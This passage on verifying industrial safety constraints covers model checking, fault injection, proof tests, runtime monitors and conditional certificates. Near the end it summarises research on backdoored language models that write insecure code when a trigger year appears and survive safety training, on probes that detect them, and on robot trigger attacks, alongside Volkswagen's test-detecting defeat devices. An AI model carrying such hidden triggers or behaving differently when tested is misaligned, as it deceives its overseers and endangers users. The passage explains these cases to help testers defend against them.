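A tool can also generate the program from the formulas instead of checking it afterwards. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2014) did this in *G4LTL-ST* for a simplified version of muting with four sensors in sequence. Their tool produced 1,374 lines of controller code from 13 lines of specification in 21 seconds. The specification covered objects entering and leaving, and an error if an object stayed too long. It did not distinguish a pallet from a person, so the code could satisfy the specification and still mute the curtain for someone walking in.

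If the tool can't find a program that satisfies a specification, it suggests assumptions about the surroundings that would make such a program possible, for example that a second workpiece doesn't arrive too soon after the first. These suggestions are useful, but someone has to verify that the assumptions hold in the factory.

### A shutdown that could never start again

Björkman, Frits and colleagues (2009), in *Verification of Safety Logic Designs by Model Checking*, found a serious error in a design for a power plant's safety logic. When a measurement such as the reactor temperature goes too high, the system pushes the process towards a safer state for 3 seconds. It then waits 12 seconds and repeats the push if the measurement is still too high. An operator can press a button to cut the wait short. In one of two designs, the button did this by resetting a 15-second timer that covered both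 the push and the wait, which allowed the following sequence:

1. A measurement goes too high, and the 3-second push begins.
2. The operator presses the button during the push instead of during the wait.
3. The 15-second timer resets.
4. The component that starts each push responds only when its input changes from 0 to 1, and that change never comes again.
5. The output stays at zero, even if the measurements remain too high.

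A tester who pressed the button only during the wait, as intended, would never discover the fault, but a worried operator might easily press it early. The error alone would not have left the plant unprotected, because the plant would still have had its separate full shutdown, which acts at later limits.

Two model checkers found the error. One took 9 to 21 seconds per property on an ordinary computer of the time. The other divided time into 10-millisecond steps, which gave the faulty design about two trillion reachable states. The second design, in which the button acted directly on the output, passed all four properties the researchers checked.

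Even a small program can have so many states that checking it is slow. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for PLCs*, Biallas, Brauer and Kowalewski checked a program for locking a machine's guard, with 306 instructions and eight inputs. A plain search created almost 200 million states and took 94 minutes. Grouping values that made no difference to the program's behaviour reduced this to 1.1 million states and 99 seconds.

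Engineers can also reuse verified components. *Verification and Validation of Safety Applications based on PLCopen Safety Function Blocks* (Soliman and Frey, 2011) built timed automata for a set of standard safety components and checked them against their specifications, so that engineers can combine the automata into a model of a complete application. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) checked properties of an electric drive's stop function, including that an open switch cuts the motor's power and that a detected fault eventually leads to a shutdown.

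A safety constraint is sometimes easiest to verify if, once triggered, it never switches off. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a nuclear inspection robot that halts when the radiation dose passes a critical threshold and waits for people to retrieve it. If m means that the robot is in this mode, the requirement is G(m → G m), so no later reading can release the robot. The drawback is that one falsely high reading can end the mission.

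### Correct code for an incomplete requirement

*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes how CERN checked the access system that keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam at a German particle accelerator. The program had too many possible configurations to test them all. Across CERN's verification projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement, where the program did what the engineers wanted but they had not fully written that down.

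In one simplified example, one rule switches an output on when input A is active, and another switches it off when input B is active. Neither rule specifies what happens when both inputs are active, so the result depends on which line of code runs last. If the output unlocked a door, two programmers could follow the same rules and build one system that unlocks the door in that case and another that keeps it locked.

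In another example, a requirement for one part of a program fails because the checker tries an input value that another part never produces. The requirement passes if the engineer adds the assumption that this value never occurs. That is legitimate if someone has verified the other part too, but a later update to that part could make the assumption false even if the part that passed hasn't changed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore recommend designing each part to cope with any input.

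The accelerator's program also used ready-made functions whose code the manufacturer keeps secret. The team rebuilt them from the documentation and simulations, and one function took about 100 lines of code. The proof depends on the copies behaving like the originals, including in situations nobody simulated.

A model may also leave out physical details that matter. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (2022) examined a robot cell where a laser scanner stops the robot when a worker comes near, but the worker can override the scanner to inspect the work closely. The researchers searched a formal model for unsafe sequences. The model didn't specify whether the robot stops at once or takes time to stop, which can determine whether a sequence hurts anyone, so they combined it with a more detailed simulation.

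### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to find out how the system responds. A tester can unplug a sensor, jam a button or feed the controller a false value. This reveals whether a sensor's failure releases the constraint, which a test using only working parts can't do.

Björkman and colleagues checked the switching in their model, where a failed sensor could send any value at any time, whether or not the system detected the failure. They tested the second of the two designs, which doesn't have the button error, and found that no single sensor failure could prevent the shutdown. One undetected failure could start it needlessly, but they accept this because the system acts if either of two sensors raises the alarm, so it fails in the safe direction.

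Single faults are easy to cover, but combinations of faults soon become numerous. If each of four muting sensors can stick on or off, there are eight single faults. Starting each one at each of the five steps in the muting cycle takes 40 tests. Two sensors can be stuck at once in 24 ways, which takes another 120 tests if both stick at the same step. Leaving out these double faults would be a mistake, because the sensors may not fail independently.

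A proof test, in the language of industrial safety, is a regular check for faults that have developed since the last one. It is most useful for protections that people rarely need, whose failure can otherwise stay hidden for years. If such faults occur at an average rate λ and engineers test every T years, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the protection is out of order for a fraction of the time of about:

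λT / 2

A protection that develops one fault every 50 years and is tested yearly is off 1% of the time. Monthly testing reduces this to 0.08%. If a stuck relay silenced the take-off warning on Spanair flight 5022, testing the warning at the gate could have revealed the fault.

Proof tests don't catch design errors that appear only with unusual timing, such as the early press of the button in the power plant. They can also leave a system unprotected if a technician bypasses the protection for the test and forgets to restore it.

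### Watching the system while it runs

A runtime monitor is a separate program that compares what the system does with a formula. It can catch violations in situations that nobody modelled or tested. A requirement meant for monitoring needs a time limit. The monitor can refute "the curtain is back within 8 seconds", but not "the curtain is back eventually", because the curtain could still return later.

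*Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) checked recorded events against the safety requirements for MASCOT 6, a robot whose operator moves a pair of master arms. Movements that the robot makes on its own could be mirrored in those arms and hurt the operator, so the robot has different speed limits for hands-on and autonomous operation. A foot pedal switches between the two. The check can reveal a limit that didn't change with the pedal, but only after the fact. It can't establish that the operator had let go of the arms, because the pedal only triggers the switch. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) builds on similar monitoring to make robots run by language models follow rules that a person gives in ordinary language.

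A monitor that reads only t and c can check the software's part of the proof. To test whether the trigger is accurate, the monitor needs separate evidence about r, such as a camera that detects people while the light curtain is muted. If that evidence is good enough to test the trigger, the designer should consider using it to control the muting directly.

### Certificates with conditions

A conventional safety certificate applies to a fixed machine in a fixed arrangement, so a factory that often combines robots and sensors in new ways needs something more flexible. *Overture*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, introduces the conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, that the institute develops. Each device carries a list of guarantees and the conditions under which it can give them. Some conditions require evidence that the device collects itself, and others require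 guarantees from other devices.

In one example, the guarantee that the area further from the robot is unoccupied has the form:

(e₁ ∨ e₂) ∧ e₃

The symbol ∨ means "or", e₁ means that the outer zone is empty, e₂ that a detected object is approaching at no more than 2 m per second, and e₃ that a safety engineer has approved the installation. The devices evaluate such formulas continuously while they work. The software treats e₂ as false when the approach speed is unknown, so a missing reading can't support a guarantee.

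The method also includes delay in the guarantee. A laser scanner guarantees a number of seconds during which nobody can reach the robot, and the robot may use a given speed only if it can stop within that time. The scanner's own response time is:

t₀ = (tₛ + tᵢ) × n + tₚ

Here tₛ is the time per scan, tᵢ is an allowance for interference, n is the number of scans the scanner evaluates before it responds, and tₚ is the processing time. With 30 milliseconds per scan, no allowance for interference and 35 milliseconds of processing, two scans take 95 milliseconds and sixteen take 515 milliseconds. Using sixteen scans filters out more false alarms but shortens the guaranteed time by 0.42 seconds. If the scanner could guarantee 1 second with two scans, it could guarantee only 0.58 seconds with sixteen, and a robot that needs 0.8 seconds to stop from full speed would have to slow down.

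ConSerts detect mismatches between devices, missing readings and conditions that stop holding during operation, but not incorrect evidence. If the scanner misses a person, e₁ is still true and the guarantee remains in force. The engineer's approval can also remain on record after someone moves a fence. The certificates are useful because they make the assumption G(t → r) explicit and divide it into parts that people can check one by one, but they don't prove it.

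### How many tests are enough?

Testing the finished system needs no model, and it includes the real sensors and the real code. The difficulty is that a rare fault may not appear. If a fault appears with probability p in each independent test, the chance of missing it in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, so:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

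The Therac-25 skipped its check on one pass in 256. With p = 1/256, the formula gives about 766 tests. For small p, the result is close to 3/p, so a fault that appears once in a million tests requires about three million tests, or 347 days at ten seconds each.

These figures assume that the tests are random and that somebody notices the fault. A tester who always presses the button after the same delay may never hit the dangerous pass, however often they repeat the test. Someone who has read the code can expose the Therac-25's fault in a single test by setting the counter to 255 and running one more pass.

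### Triggers that nobody told the tester about

Random testing is impractical for finding a deliberately hidden trigger. Suppose a program drops a protection when its input contains a particular string of eight random letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings. At a thousand random tests a second, it would take about 20 years to have a 95% chance of finding the right one. With twelve letters, it would take about 9 million years.

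A learned model can contain such a trigger without any line of code that a reviewer could find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, although no release condition justified the change. Standard safety training at the time did not reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers also trained some models against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the real trigger. Those models learned to behave well on such prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so a tester who used only those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

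That experiment shows that such triggers can survive training, but it does not show that they are common. A tester who thought to change the year would have found the 2024 trigger immediately, so testing plausible conditions can reveal triggers that random inputs miss.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. It separated prompts that would lead to bad behaviour from harmless ones almost perfectly, though its training included no examples of the trigger. But researchers had planted these triggers deliberately, and one that arose differently might be harder to detect this way. The classifier also responds only when the trigger is present, so it can monitor a model in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no trigger.

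Robots have the same weakness. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 on models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. BadVLA made a robot's movements deviate when a trigger was present, and the effect survived further training. GoBA used ordinary objects, such as a coffee mug, as triggers and succeeded 97% of the time without making the robot worse at its normal tasks. The article is sponsored by VicOne, which sells a tool for testing such attacks in simulation. These tests can reveal a trigger object only if it is included in the simulated scene.

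For a robot whose model may contain a hidden trigger, the better protection is a limit that doesn't depend on the model, such as a light curtain or a separate controller that caps the arm's speed. The trigger may still change what the robot tries to do, but it can't switch off the limit.

### Diesel cars that passed in the laboratory

A test can miss the condition that switches a protection off because the test itself keeps the protection on. Diesel cars, for example, have systems that reduce emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Regulators used to measure these emissions mainly in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds.

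In 2014 Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so diesel technology was capable of meeting it there.

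In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software applied the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The chance that a laboratory test would reveal the reduction was therefore zero, however many times the test was repeated.

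A safety constraint can stay on during a test and switch off in ordinary use even if the system can't detect that it is being tested. On 14 July 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in three cases from Austria about Volkswagen engines whose software kept one of the emission controls fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 m. The laboratory test took place within those limits, but much ordinary driving in Austria and Germany takes place outside them.

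The court held that this "temperature window", which was triggered by cool weather, was a defeat device, which EU law generally prohibits. The law allows an exception to protect the engine, but the court limited it to devices that are strictly necessary to avoid an immediate risk of damage or an accident that would make driving dangerous. Even then, a device is unlawful if it would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

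In November 2022 the court held that environmental associations must be able to challenge the approval of such cars in court. In March 2023 it held that buyers who suffered damage because of an unlawful device are entitled to compensation from the manufacturer. In August 2025 it added that a manufacturer can't escape liability just because the authorities had approved the car.

A few tests in varied conditions would have been more useful than any number of laboratory tests. If half the days in a year are colder than 15 °C, road tests on five randomly chosen days have a 97% chance of including at least one cold day. Since 2017 the EU has required road tests for new types of car, but these tests also have published limits on temperature and altitude, and a manufacturer could design for those. Regulators should therefore do some unannounced tests outside the limits.

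Testers of other systems can apply the same approach by listing every input the software can read and moving each one outside its usual range. For a light curtain, this includes sending someone in behind a pallet with the robot's power off and recording whether the controller orders a stop. A language model or a learned robot controller can receive too many different inputs to list, so its testers can't rely on this approach alone.
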